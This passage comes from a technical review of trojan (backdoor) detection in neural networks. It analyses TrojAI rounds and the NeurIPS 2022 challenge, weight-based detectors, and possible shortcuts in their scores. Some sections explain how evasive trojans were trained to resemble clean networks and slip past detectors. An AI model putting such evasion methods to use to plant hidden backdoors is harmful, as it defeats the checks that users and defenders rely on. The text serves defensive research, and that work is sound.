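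Adversarial training could plausibly have a different effect. If strong training makes some trojans fail and those networks are rejected, weak training will be more common among the released trojaned networks than among the clean ones, much as in the earlier learning-rate example. Suppose half of each group has strong training and only strongly trained trojaned networks are rejected. A detector that used this difference would have an AUC of 0.51 if 10 percent of those strongly trained trojaned networks were rejected and 0.58 if half were. The organizers could prevent this by replacing each rejected network with one that has the same settings, or by removing a matching clean network.

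None of these sources measured a selection cue in the TrojAI rounds, so such a cue remains only a possibility. The rejected networks come with metadata, so someone could count them by label and setting in each round to see whether the filter shifted the mix of settings among the trojaned models.

### Which models the Round 4 detectors got wrong

Reese and colleagues analyzed the fourth round in detail, covering 288 models that the teams had not had for training and 14 detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. Ten detectors came from a team listed as Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and four from one listed as TrinitySRITrojAI. The researchers kept about half of the 60 properties recorded for each model, leaving out those that were irrelevant or largely repeated others.

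For each detector, the analysts trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would classify it correctly. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the model trained for more than 20 epochs, and each result determines the next test. The analysts then computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that went into it. A property's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that property is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the properties. Averaging the absolute Shapley values over all the models gives an approximate shift in detection accuracy for each property.

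| Property of the model | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.54 |
| Background image dataset | 0.89 |
| Probability of fog | 2.43 |
| Probability of rain | 3.67 |
| Number of classes | 5.37 |
| Epochs trained | 4.66 / 4.11 |
| Accuracy on poisoned test images | 1.80 / 7.80 |
| Accuracy on poisoned validation images | 3.93 / 1.69 |

*Where there are two values, the first is for Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and the second for TrinitySRITrojAI.*

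Architecture and background images had little effect on detection. The detectors did worse on trojaned models that had trained for fewer epochs or had lower accuracy on poisoned images. If that accuracy means how often the model gave the attacker's label, the second result is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the detectors found strong trojans more easily than weak ones. There would be no reason to expect this from a detector that relied only on an unrelated training setting. But weak trojans may also be more common in models that trained briefly, and the analysis doesn't separate the effects of trojan strength and training length.

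The share of training images that carried the trigger had a larger effect, 8.40 points on average. If detectors relied on the lopsided labels that heavy poisoning produces, heavily poisoned models should have been easier to detect. The direction of the effect could have helped to test this, but the report contradicts itself on it. According to its discussion of the results, detection became harder as the share rose, but its conclusion lists lower shares among the factors that made detection hard.

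The trees are a weak point. They had an average F1 score of 95 percent, which the analysts took as grounds for "relative confidence". F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. If "correct" counts as the positive answer and a detector classifies 85 percent of models correctly, a tree that always predicts "correct" has an F1 of 92 percent. The analysts also let the trees grow to any depth and seem to have scored them partly on the same models they were trained on, so some of the patterns may have arisen by chance in these 288 models.

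The analysts warn that they did not control some factors. Each model had its own probability of fog and rain in its images, and some values were much more common than others, so they advise caution about both results. The number of epochs and the accuracy were also uncontrolled, because they depended on how training went. The selected properties allowed for about 900 million combinations, and the round contained around 300 of them. Each additional image model trained to fill the gaps would have taken 5 to 10 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

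A few unusual models can distort an analysis of how the number of classes affects detection. The data included some models with 75 or 95 classes that the organizers had made for another study. When these were excluded, one team's detectors were more sensitive to small numbers of classes and the other team's to large numbers, so the effect probably came from the teams' methods rather than the models.

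Some of the Round 4 findings reversed in a later image round in September 2022, for which the organizers had controlled fog and rain. In Round 4, detectors did worse on models with less fog and rain and on less accurate models. In the later round, they did slightly worse on models with more fog (84 percent correct, compared with 87 percent for models with little or none) and worse on more accurate models. The teams had improved their detectors and the models had changed, so the later results don't show that the earlier ones were wrong, but they are a good reason not to generalize from Round 4.

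### Why sensitivity does not prove a shortcut

Suppose a detector tends to flag models that trained for a long time, and classifies these percentages of models correctly:

| | Long training | Short training |
|---|---|---|
| **Trojaned** | 90 | 60 |
| **Clean** | 60 | 90 |

If half of the trojaned models and half of the clean ones trained for a long time, the detector is right 75 percent of the time. Its tendency to flag models that trained for a long time helps it on some models and hurts it equally on others, so training length is a nuisance factor. If instead 80 percent of the trojaned models and 20 percent of the clean ones trained for a long time, the same detector is right 84 percent of the time. The extra 9 points come entirely from the uneven distribution of training lengths, which is a configuration cue.

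The detector is sensitive to training length in both populations, so its sensitivity does not reveal which of the two we have. A sensitivity analysis can also miss a shortcut. If training length separated the two groups completely, a detector could use it to classify every model correctly. There would then be no mistakes for a decision tree to predict, and the shift for epochs would be zero.

In Round 4, the detectors had trouble with trojaned models that had been trained only briefly. They may have learned to treat long training as a sign of a trojan, or longer training may have produced stronger trojans that were easier to find. Only the first explanation implies that the detectors would also wrongly flag clean models that had trained for a long time. The analysis doesn't report whether they did, or how the number of epochs differed between clean and trojaned models, so there is no good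 reason to call training length a shortcut in Round 4.

### Clean models that most detectors flagged

The program's researchers also studied false alarms by taking each team's best detector for a round and identifying the clean test models that at least half of the teams misclassified. There were 7 such models out of 50 in the first round, 2 of 72 in the second, 11 of 144 in the third and 6 of 144 in the fourth. The researchers called them candidates for "natural vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that arise in ordinary training and may look like trojans.

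To find what the six flagged models in Round 4 had in common, they compared the distribution of each setting among those models with that in 10,000 random groups of six clean models. A setting counted as significant if the flagged models were more unusual than 95 percent of the random groups. Only ε, the strength of adversarial training, was significant. Most of the flagged models had the largest ε in the round, although many other clean models with a fairly large ε were not flagged.

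This result is weak evidence on its own, because it rests on six models and a test with a 95 percent threshold will pass about one unrelated setting in twenty by chance. The flagged models in the following round, which used text classifiers, also tended to have stronger adversarial training. The researchers list this as a general trend, though it did not hold in every round.

The pattern could mean that ε leaked the label. But a detector would benefit from treating a large ε as suspicious only if trojaned models had larger values on average than clean ones, and the study doesn't report that they did. The release filter would probably have had the opposite effect. If strong adversarial training made trojans fail more often, the trojaned models that passed the filter would have smaller values, and a detector that had learned this would be less likely to flag a clean model with a large ε.

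A nuisance factor seems more likely. Adversarial training changes how a network responds to small input changes, which many detectors measure. Reese and colleagues report that it was also associated with how well detectors did on trojaned models. The effect on the scores would have been modest. If a detector ranked all six clean models above every trojaned one and made no other mistakes, its AUC would still be 138/144, or 0.96. The 14 detectors in the sensitivity analysis averaged about 0.90, so most of their errors must have had other causes.

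The third possibility is that the six models did have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and the detectors picked them up. To investigate this kind of weakness in the models from September 2022, the researchers searched for patches that would make each model misclassify signs. They repeated the search from five random starting points and varied the size and position of the patch. The smallest patches on the signs covered 5 to 15 percent of a sign, similar to the planted triggers.

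In the trojaned models, some of these searches rediscovered the trojan. Among the small patches that worked more than 80 percent of the time on a class affected by a planted trigger, 73 percent made the model assign the images to that trigger's target class. Excluding the rediscovered trojans, patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which nearly always worked. The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but had not distorted the program's scores.

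That conclusion is reasonable for the later round, where most teams had misclassified only one of the 108 clean models. It doesn't explain the six from Round 4, which the researchers did not attack with patches. If a small patch could reliably fool one of those six, a buyer would want to know, even though the warning would count as a mistake in the competition.

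## Detectors that read only the weights: results from TrojAI rounds 10 to 18

In TrojAI's later rounds, some of the highest scores went to detectors that read only a model's weights, without running the model or searching for a trigger. Two of these, one from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and one from Huster and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.95 or more on most of the rounds with available results. Neither produces a patch or phrase that can be tested as a trigger, so the scores are the only evidence that they found trojans.

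### The ICSI pipeline

Reese and colleagues describe the ICSI detector, a typical weight classifier that trains a standard method, such as a random forest, on statistics of the weights.

Each statistic covers either a whole layer or one channel, which is a slice of a layer that handles, for example, the red part of an image. Using whole-layer statistics gives fewer numbers to examine but can hide a local change. If a trojan raises the mean weight of one channel out of 64 by 0.064, the mean of the layer rises by only 0.001.

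Besides extremes, averages and norms, the pipeline computes the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies inputs in different directions. If a trojan made a layer react strongly to one pattern, the largest singular value might rise while the average weight barely changed. A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array that must first be flattened into a matrix, and the singular values depend on how it is flattened.

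### The linear weight classifier

Huster and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum of a model's own parameters could separate trojaned models from clean ones. Their detector works on tensors, the arrays in which a network stores its parameters (one for a layer's weights, another for its biases). Its full procedure is as follows:

1. Group the models by architecture, and drop any tensor whose size differs between models, such as the final layer when the models have different numbers of classes.
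2. Subtract the weights of a reference model, the clean model from which the organizers fine-tuned all the others.
3. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
4. Optionally, sort the numbers within each tensor.
5. Train a classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out training models.
6. Score every single weight in those tensors, and keep the best 1,000.
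7. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 weights by a coefficient, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability.

The score for weight *k* in step 6 is

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|,

where AUCₖ is the AUC of a detector that uses only that weight. A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because it separates the groups equally well in the opposite direction.

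This kind of selection will always find weights that look informative. Suppose there are 40 training models, half of them trojaned, and 10 million weights that have nothing to do with the label. The AUC of a single weight then varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the weights vary independently, the best 1,000 will all have an AUC of at least 0.86 or at most 0.14. Good separation on the training models is therefore very weak evidence that the selected weights can detect trojans, and only a test on other models can show whether they do.

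### What sorting keeps and loses

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Two training runs can produce networks that do the same thing with their neurons in different positions, so the 500th weight of one network may have no counterpart in the 500th weight of the other. Sorting each tensor from its smallest number to its largest removes this problem. Suppose a neuron in a sign classifier has three weights, one each for "red", "round" and "yellow square":

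| Network | Weights as stored | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Clean, with its inputs stored in another order | 0.1, 0.5, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Trojaned by exchanging two weights | 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Trojaned by enlarging one weight | 0.5, −0.2, 0.9 | −0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |

The two clean networks do the same thing, and sorting their weights makes them identical. Sorting keeps every value, so the first entry is always the minimum and the last is always the maximum, but it loses track of which input each value belongs to. The third network now reacts to yellow squares as strongly as the clean networks react to red, so nobody could tell them apart after sorting. A detector could still notice the fourth network because its largest weight has grown.

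Sorting helps when networks start from different random weights, as in the NeurIPS 2022 challenge, and tends to hurt when they share a starting model. In round 15, where the organizers fine-tuned language models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The round 11 results are inconsistent. Huster and colleagues report that sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 on another, but their leaderboard score for that round was 0.99 with or without it.

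### Scores by round

The table gives the AUC for the ICSI pipeline, the linear classifier in its base configuration (all the steps above except sorting), and the best competing detector on the leaderboard when Huster and colleagues made the comparison.

| Round | Task | ICSI pipeline | Linear classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
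| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

The linear classifier's scores come from sequestered test models on NIST's machines, so the chance selection described above cannot have inflated them. Reese and colleagues don't say whether the ICSI scores come from sequestered models or from released models that the team held back from training, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

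Huster and colleagues used the same method on every round, while most of their competitors tailored a detector to each one, so the method's results are more impressive than the column of near-ties suggests. The method also needs little compute. The similarly simple ICSI pipeline took about ten minutes to process all the models in round 12, but 34 hours for round 13 because it computed singular values for so many tensors.

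The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. In round 16 the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, no better than answering 0.5 every time. The ICSI pipeline did considerably worse in round 18, with a cross-entropy of 0.97.

A weight classifier from SRI did less well, scoring 0.68 in round 11 and 0.67 in round 12. It ignored the order of both neurons and layers, and took histograms of each layer's weights and singular values as input. SRI's researchers suspected that requiring the classifier to ignore layer order was too strict, or that the histograms left out too much. If they were right about layer order, the successful detectors depended on information about where in the network each value came from.

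### Without the reference model

Huster and colleagues also ran their detector without subtracting a reference model. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10, from 0.99 to 0.97 in round 11 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs more than doubled in rounds 10 and 15.

The reinforcement-learning models in rounds 14 and 16 started from random weights. The results didn't change in those rounds, presumably because there was nothing to subtract.

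Subtracting the reference weights shifts all the models equally, so it cannot by itself make two groups easier to separate with a weighted sum. It helps when combined with division by the standard deviation, which then adjusts for how much fine-tuning changed a tensor instead of how large the tensor was originally. The detector still works fairly well without the subtraction, so a shared starting model improves the scores but doesn't account for them.

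### Round 13

The models in round 13 find objects in an image and draw a box around each one. With 192 test models, chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.04 in either direction, assuming that half were trojaned. The linear classifier's 0.52 is therefore no better than guessing, and none of its six variants did better than 0.56. According to Huster and colleagues, only one detector on the leaderboard got above 0.8. It used a form of trigger inversion and reached 0.93, so the trojans were detectable.

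Huster and colleagues blame differences in distribution and triggers between the training and test models. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the official description of the round, doesn't mention such a difference, but it does describe an unusually varied set of models. Some detected artificial traffic signs in street scenes, and others detected objects in aerial photographs. A trigger could change an object's label, delete its box, move the box or add a new one, and some triggers worked only with the right position, color, texture or shape.

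A shortage of training models is a less convincing explanation. The linear classifier generally needs about 50 training models per architecture, and round 13 had about 43 (128 models across three architectures). But the detector scored 0.97 in round 15, which had only 40 per architecture.

The detector's cross-entropy in round 13 was 1.14, so it gave many wrong answers with high confidence. Huster and colleagues chose the logistic regression's regularization strength by testing it on held-out training models. If those models had shown no difference between the groups, this procedure should have favored answers close to 0.5 and a cross-entropy near 0.69. The confident errors suggest that the groups did differ in the released models, in some way that the test models did not share. However, if the researchers selected the 1,000 weights before holding any models out, chance differences could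 have produced the same false confidence. They don't report the detector's accuracy on the held-out models, which would show which explanation is correct.

The ICSI score of 0.75 also supports a mismatch if it came from the released models, but counts against one if it came from the test set. SRI got 0.51 with a related method that computes how a model's weights would change in response to images with triggers. Its researchers suggested that such varied triggers might leave no consistent mark on the weights.

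Round 13 was also meant to test whether spare capacity in a model hides trojans. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told entrants that the round's models had more spare capacity than models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. NIST had used COCO for round 10, where the linear classifier scored 0.96. Its fall to 0.52 in round 13 fits this idea, but the images and triggers also changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

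### Why trojans might leave regular marks

According to the capacity argument, a network with a hard task needs all its weights for it, so learning a trojan as well forces visible changes. A large network with an easy task would have spare weights, and the trojan can be spread over them in changes too small to notice. Reese and colleagues show that detection gets worse as models grow when the dataset and trigger are held fixed. They add that larger models yield more statistics, which makes overfitting more likely, and that different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

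The malware rounds fit this account. According to Reese and colleagues, the networks in round 12 had two to seven layers and took as input 135 numbers describing a PDF file. The ICSI pipeline scored 0.99 on them. If the malware rounds are numbered by date, round 18 used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which are large networks for classifying 28-by-28 images of network traffic. The pipeline scored 0.72 on that round.

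The round 9 results suggest the same thing. The round had about 23 training models for each of its nine combinations of language task and architecture, which was too few for the linear classifier. When Huster and colleagues added the published test models to the training set, the AUC on the holdout models averaged 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector did better on two simpler architectures than on RoBERTa.

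None of this is strong evidence that the detectors respond to trojans. A difference in training length would probably also be harder to detect in a large network when the detector has few examples to learn from.

A more specific mechanism concerns the final layer. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines the row of weights that this layer holds for each class. At each training step, the row for class *i* changes by

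η (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) **z**,

where η is the learning rate, **z** is the list of features that the earlier layers computed from the image, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the image's label is class *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for the labeled class. In most image classifiers the features are never negative, so images labeled with a class push its weights up and all other images push them down.

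Normally, a class's row grows only in the direction of that class's own features. But if an attacker relabels triggered pictures of every kind of sign as "speed limit", the speed-limit row grows in the direction of every sign's features, so its average weight should be higher than the other rows'.

To test for this, Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and compute

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

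Suppose a network has eight classes, seven with averages ranging from −0.03 to 0.01 and one with an average of 0.05. Then Q = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. This is above 0.468, the standard cutoff for eight classes at 90 percent confidence, so the eighth class counts as an outlier. Labeled models are needed only if the user wants a better threshold.

Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 trojaned and 502 clean models from TrojAI's second round. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 percent of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. For triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image, they report that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2 percent and wrongly flagged 9 percent. But their table of error rates lists 16.3 percent missed at the same 9 percent false-alarm rate, so the method was probably much weaker on filter triggers than they state in the text.

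This evidence has an advantage over the AUC of a general weight classifier because the mechanism predicts which class should stand out. Longer training alone would not explain why the extra weight appears in the target class specifically. In the TrojAI models that Fields and colleagues plot, the row with raised weights is the target class's.

Label imbalance could also raise that row. The researchers addressed this with a set of German traffic signs in which one class has 210 training images and another has 2,250. The clean networks they plotted had no outlying row. In the trojaned networks, the target class stood out whether it was the rare sign or the common one. This makes label imbalance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because none of the 43 classes dominated the clean data the way a target class does when an attacker poisons up to half of the images.

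The signature has several known exceptions:

- In an age classifier with a trojan, the target's average weight had risen compared with a clean version of the same network, but it had started so low that it still didn't stand out.
- When Fields and colleagues penalized the gap between the target's row and the others during training, the signature disappeared. Accuracy fell from 97.6 to 95.8 percent and the attack success rate from 99.1 to 98.3 percent. The penalty left an odd cluster of small negative weights in the target's row, which a defender could look for instead.
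- *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* re-examines the idea on seven backdoored models and finds clearly raised target weights in some of them, but apparently not in all.
- Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, found no shift in trojaned versions of nine models that check code for defects or duplicates, even when they had trained only the final layer.

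Hussain and colleagues suggest that their models were too large and their triggers too subtle to leave a visible mark. A simpler reason may be that the argument about the final layer depends on features that are never negative, while language models often compute features of both signs, so the pushes can cancel out. The researchers also poisoned only 2 to 5 percent of the training data, and among the TrojAI models, Q tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned a larger share.

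### What the linear classifier could be using

The final-layer signature is the best available account of how a trojan could leave a regular mark on a model's weights, but it can't explain much of the linear classifier's success. The classifier discards the final layer when models have different numbers of classes. Even when it keeps that layer, it uses weights at fixed positions, and the signature's position would change with the target class.

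The linear classifier can work without sorting only if particular weights shift in the same direction in most trojaned models, whatever the trigger and target. This might happen if the trojans all used the same sensitive part of a shared starting model. A difference in training between trojaned and clean models would also cause it. Eilertsen et al. and Unterthiner et al. showed that weights can contain detailed information about a network's training settings and accuracy. Huster et al. don't report which weights their detector selected.

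In the reinforcement-learning rounds, Huster and colleagues' detector scored slightly better without sorting (1.00 in round 14 and 0.89 in round 16) than with it, even though they argue that networks trained from random weights have to be sorted for their neurons to line up. It's unclear why. Every model in a round may have started from the same random weights, or the detector may have relied on the few parameters whose positions have a fixed meaning, such as those tied to particular actions. Or the trojaned models may have differed across a whole layer, so that it didn't matter which neuron was which. The ICSI pipeline scored 0.99 in round 14, partly from whole-layer statistics, which fits the last explanation. Learning the attacker's behavior could change a whole layer, but so could training for longer, and the published results don't separate the two.

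Round 12 is better evidence of trojan detection. The organizers inserted the trigger into harmless PDF files and kept the label "benign", so poisoning did not change how common each label was. Reese and colleagues describe a single training recipe for the round's models, with 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. If both clean and trojaned models were trained this way, neither label imbalance nor training length can explain the ICSI score of 0.99. But the networks varied in depth and activation function, and the report doesn't say whether clean and trojaned models had the same mix.

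No one has demonstrated a shortcut in these rounds, or shown that either detector would keep its score on models from another source. The round 13 results suggest that the linear classifier might not.

### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Huster and colleagues came closest to testing this in their experiment, mentioned earlier, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another. The 400 networks had two architectures, one fully connected and one convolutional, and all started from random weights. The triggers were a checkerboard, which makes only a small total change to the image, and a watermark, which changes no single pixel by much. Both worked essentially every time.

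The last two columns of the table give the AUC without and with sorting.

| Architecture | Trained on | Tested on | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted detector learned something that both kinds of trojaned network shared and the clean ones mostly lacked. It can't have memorized individual clean networks, because it was tested on new ones. The 0.83 shows that the transfer was incomplete in at least one case.

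The features the trojaned networks shared may still have come from the way one team made them. Huster and colleagues report the accuracy and attack success rate of each group, but not how many images they poisoned, how they relabeled them or how long they trained each group. Some differences in training could remain even when the trigger changed. For example, if poisoning added images to the training set, the trojaned networks would have taken more training steps. If both triggers came with the same relabeling, all the trojaned networks would have been trained on labels skewed in the same way.

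Accuracy isn't fully ruled out either. The accuracies of the clean and trojaned groups match only to the nearest whole percent, so they could differ by almost one point. If accuracy varied from network to network with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a half-point difference between the groups would be enough for an AUC of 0.88.

More recent tests have a similar limitation. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for trojans in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a language model to change its behavior. The detector is trained on 100 poisoned adapters and tested on 50 new ones, along with clean adapters. The 50 poisoned test adapters contain the same two types of attack, with the same range of poisoning rates, as the training adapters.

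## The NeurIPS 2022 challenge: trojaned networks trained to resemble clean ones

The organizers of the NeurIPS 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge trained trojaned networks to resemble clean ones, which made existing detectors less accurate. Entrants still distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, several of them by examining the networks' weights. Either the organizers' procedure failed to hide some traces of the trojans, or it introduced a new difference, because it gave the trojaned networks a second stage of training that the clean ones may not have had.

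### How the organizers made the networks

The detection track had four image-classification tasks. The organizers trained five-layer convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Wide Residual Networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and Vision Transformers on GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the training, validation and test sets each had 1,000 networks, split evenly across the tasks. Each set therefore had 250 networks per task, about 125 of them trojaned.

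Half of the trojans used a patch of random black and white pixels, with a different size and position in each network. The others blended random noise into the whole image. When its trigger was present, a trojaned network gave the same answer for every image, and the organizers chose that answer at random for each network. A detector therefore could not succeed by learning a single target class or trigger position.

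The usual way to make such a network is to train it from scratch on poisoned data. Mazeika and colleagues instead took a clean network and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training, this time with the trojan. They added "various similarity losses" that kept it close to the distribution of clean networks, and a specificity loss that made it behave normally when the trigger was wrong. The competition paper leaves the formulas to a companion paper, *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, but training of this kind has the general form

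L = L_clean + L_trojan + λ L_similarity + μ L_specificity.

The first term penalizes wrong answers on ordinary images, and the second penalizes triggered images that don't produce the attacker's answer. The third grows as the network differs more from clean ones, and the fourth grows when a wrong trigger changes the network's answers. The numbers λ and μ are the weights on the last two terms.

### What the similarity losses hide

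A trojaned network made by fine-tuning shares most of its history with a clean one. If both started from the same kind of random weights and went through the same first stage of training, a detector cannot use those factors to tell them apart. The similarity losses then limit how much fine-tuning changes the network.

The organizers measured the effect on MNIST in a separate track, which scored evasive trojans by how poorly detectors distinguished submitted networks from clean ones. The best of three detectors had an AUC of 0.941 on trojaned networks trained in the standard way and 0.739 on networks made with the organizers' evasive method. One detector was MNTD, and the other two were based on accuracy and specificity, so the organizers had at least considered accuracy as a cue.

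How a similarity loss hides a trojan depends on what the loss measures. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the network's weights and their starting values, and the trojan needs a group of weights to rise by 0.1 in total. Raising one weight by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, while raising 100 weights by 0.001 each adds only 0.0001. Training will therefore favor many tiny changes over one large one, which defeats a detector that looks for a few unusual weights.

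Tiny changes to individual weights can make trojaned networks easy to detect if the changes tend to go in the same direction. Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights that vary independently among clean networks with a standard deviation of 1, and each weight is 0.04 higher on average in trojaned networks. A detector that uses one weight has an AUC of 0.51. The average of all the weights has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a detector that uses the average has an AUC of 0.998. A loss could also match the layer averages, but the spread or extremes of the weights might still differ, and the organizers could only match the properties they thought to include.

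### Did the clean networks get the same extra training?

The competition paper and website describe fine-tuning only for trojaned networks. They don't say whether the organizers also gave the clean networks a second stage of training, or shortened the first stage for the trojaned ones to compensate. If the organizers did neither, training length was a configuration cue.

A second stage of training could change a network's weights even without inserting a trojan. In the earlier weight-decay example, weights that the training examples did not affect shrank by about 5 percent over an extra epoch of 1,000 steps. The similarity losses would resist this change as well as those caused by a trojan, since they penalize any distance from clean networks. This makes training length harder to infer from the weights, but nobody has shown that it makes the inference impossible.

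The rule against loopholes that the Trojan Detection Challenge's organizers added in July 2022 suggests that the trojaned and clean networks may have differed in training length. One of the organizers' examples of a loophole was num_batches_tracked, a count of the training batches processed by a batch normalization layer, which is a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal signals. A fine-tuned network would have a higher count than the clean network it came from unless someone reset it. The organizers may have listed the counter only as a precaution. They described such discrepancies as easy to patch. The counter is easy to reset, but resetting it would not undo the additional batches' effect on the weights.

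A fair comparison would have required fine-tuning every clean network for the same number of steps and with the same losses, but without a trojan. Without that comparison, a detector that recognizes fine-tuned networks would score as well as one that recognizes trojans.

### Training the networks to respond only to their own trigger

A network trained to react to one patch of random pixels may also react to others. The organizers built a simple detector around this weakness. It pastes random triggers onto ordinary images, runs the network on them and averages the probabilities it gives to each class. If *p̄*_c is the average for class *c*, the detector's score is the negative entropy

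Σ *p̄*_c ln *p̄*_c,

which is higher when the answers concentrate on a few classes. Suppose there are ten classes with equally many images in each. A network that ignores the random triggers spreads its answers evenly and scores −2.30. If the triggers set off a trojan on 40 percent of the images, the target class gets 46 percent of the answers and every other class gets 6 percent, so the score rises to −1.88.

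The specificity loss is meant to remove this giveaway by training the network to answer normally when it sees the wrong trigger. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, the organizers included the detector among their baselines because it can very easily find trojans without specificity. They did not publish its score in the detection track, so it's unclear how well this training worked against it.

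Specificity training could also add a cue. A trojaned network is trained on images with random patches and noise, and if the clean networks never saw such images, they may make more mistakes on them. A detector could then flag the networks that make unusually few mistakes. This is only a possibility in the detection track, but something similar happened in the evasive-trojans track, where entrants pushed the AUC of the accuracy and specificity detectors below 0.5, so reversing those detectors' scores would have given better results than chance.

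### The loophole in the validation networks

The loophole that prompted the July rule became known two days after the validation phase opened. Unlike the possible cues above, it was a demonstrated shortcut in the detection track's validation networks. The organizers didn't say what it was or how much it could raise a score. They deleted the submissions made on the old networks and marked the first version of *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022) as deprecated.

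MNTD's AUC was 0.09 lower on the replacement networks. The organizers suspected random variation in the attack specifications (the triggers and targets), which they had drawn from a wide distribution. That can't easily explain so large a drop. For an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7, random variation among 1,000 independently generated networks changes the result by about 0.017, and the difference between two such sets by about 0.024. Retraining MNTD adds some variation, but an organizer told ildefons (2022), in *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*, that it shouldn't exceed a few percentage points.

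The two validation sets therefore probably differed in some other way, though that difference was not necessarily the loophole. MNTD classifies a network by its outputs, so it could not have detected a batch counter or a difference in Python classes, the rule's other example.

### Detection results

The table gives the AUC of the three leading teams and the organizers' baselines. For the final round, the organizers made 1,000 new MNIST networks and trojaned half of them with a method that a team called NJUST had developed in the evasive-trojans track.

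| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Exness | 0.9998 | 0.997 |
| QCRI | 0.9996 | – |
| HRI | 0.995 | – |
| Di Tang | – | 1.000 |
| IUB | – | 1.000 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

*A dash means that the team was not in the published top three.*

In the detection track, 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network can be formed from the test set, and Exness ranked only about 50 of them in the wrong order.

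The baselines may be somewhat weaker than they could have been. Mantas Mazeika (2022), in *Primary Round Concluded*, told entrants that the organizers had rewritten Neural Cleanse for another software library and adapted ABS, which looks for neurons that respond abnormally when stimulated, to the competition's networks. They had not yet asked the original developers to check either version. The organizers had also tried a detector based on the topology of a network's connections. When tak (2022), in *open code without license*, asked about using that detector's code, an organizer replied that the unmodified version had not done very well on their trojans. Better implementations might have narrowed the gap, but this explanation does not apply to MNTD.

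Mazeika and colleagues describe two kinds of weight classifier among the leading entries. The Exness team's simple layer statistics, described earlier, worked well on MNIST and both CIFAR tasks. The IUB team applied a deep time-series classifier directly to the weights. The organizers checked the winners' code for rule violations, which should have caught a detector that read a batch counter but would not have caught one that inferred extra training from the weights, because the rules permitted that inference.

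The final round is the better evidence that these detectors had learned something general. The website had announced that entrants would get no new training networks and should use their methods from the primary round unmodified. If they kept to this, detectors developed on one way of inserting trojans also worked on another, even where MNTD was no better than guessing. However, the NJUST networks may also have been made by training clean networks further, in which case Exness and IUB could have recognized the further training in both rounds. The rules also let teams use unlabeled test networks, for instance by clustering them, which could help entrants find any consistent difference between clean and trojaned networks.

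Results from another track show that the networks did contain detectable information about their trojans. Every network in that track was trojaned, and entrants had to identify the target class. The best team, HRI, was right 98.6 percent of the time and Exness 95.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing. Differences between clean and trojaned networks don't help with this task, and neither does training length. Exness could therefore find traces of a particular trojan, though we don't know that its detection entry relied on them. Entrants were much worse at recovering the trigger's location and shape. HRI's predicted areas had an average intersection over union of only 28.4 percent with the true ones.

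### The linear weight classifier on these networks

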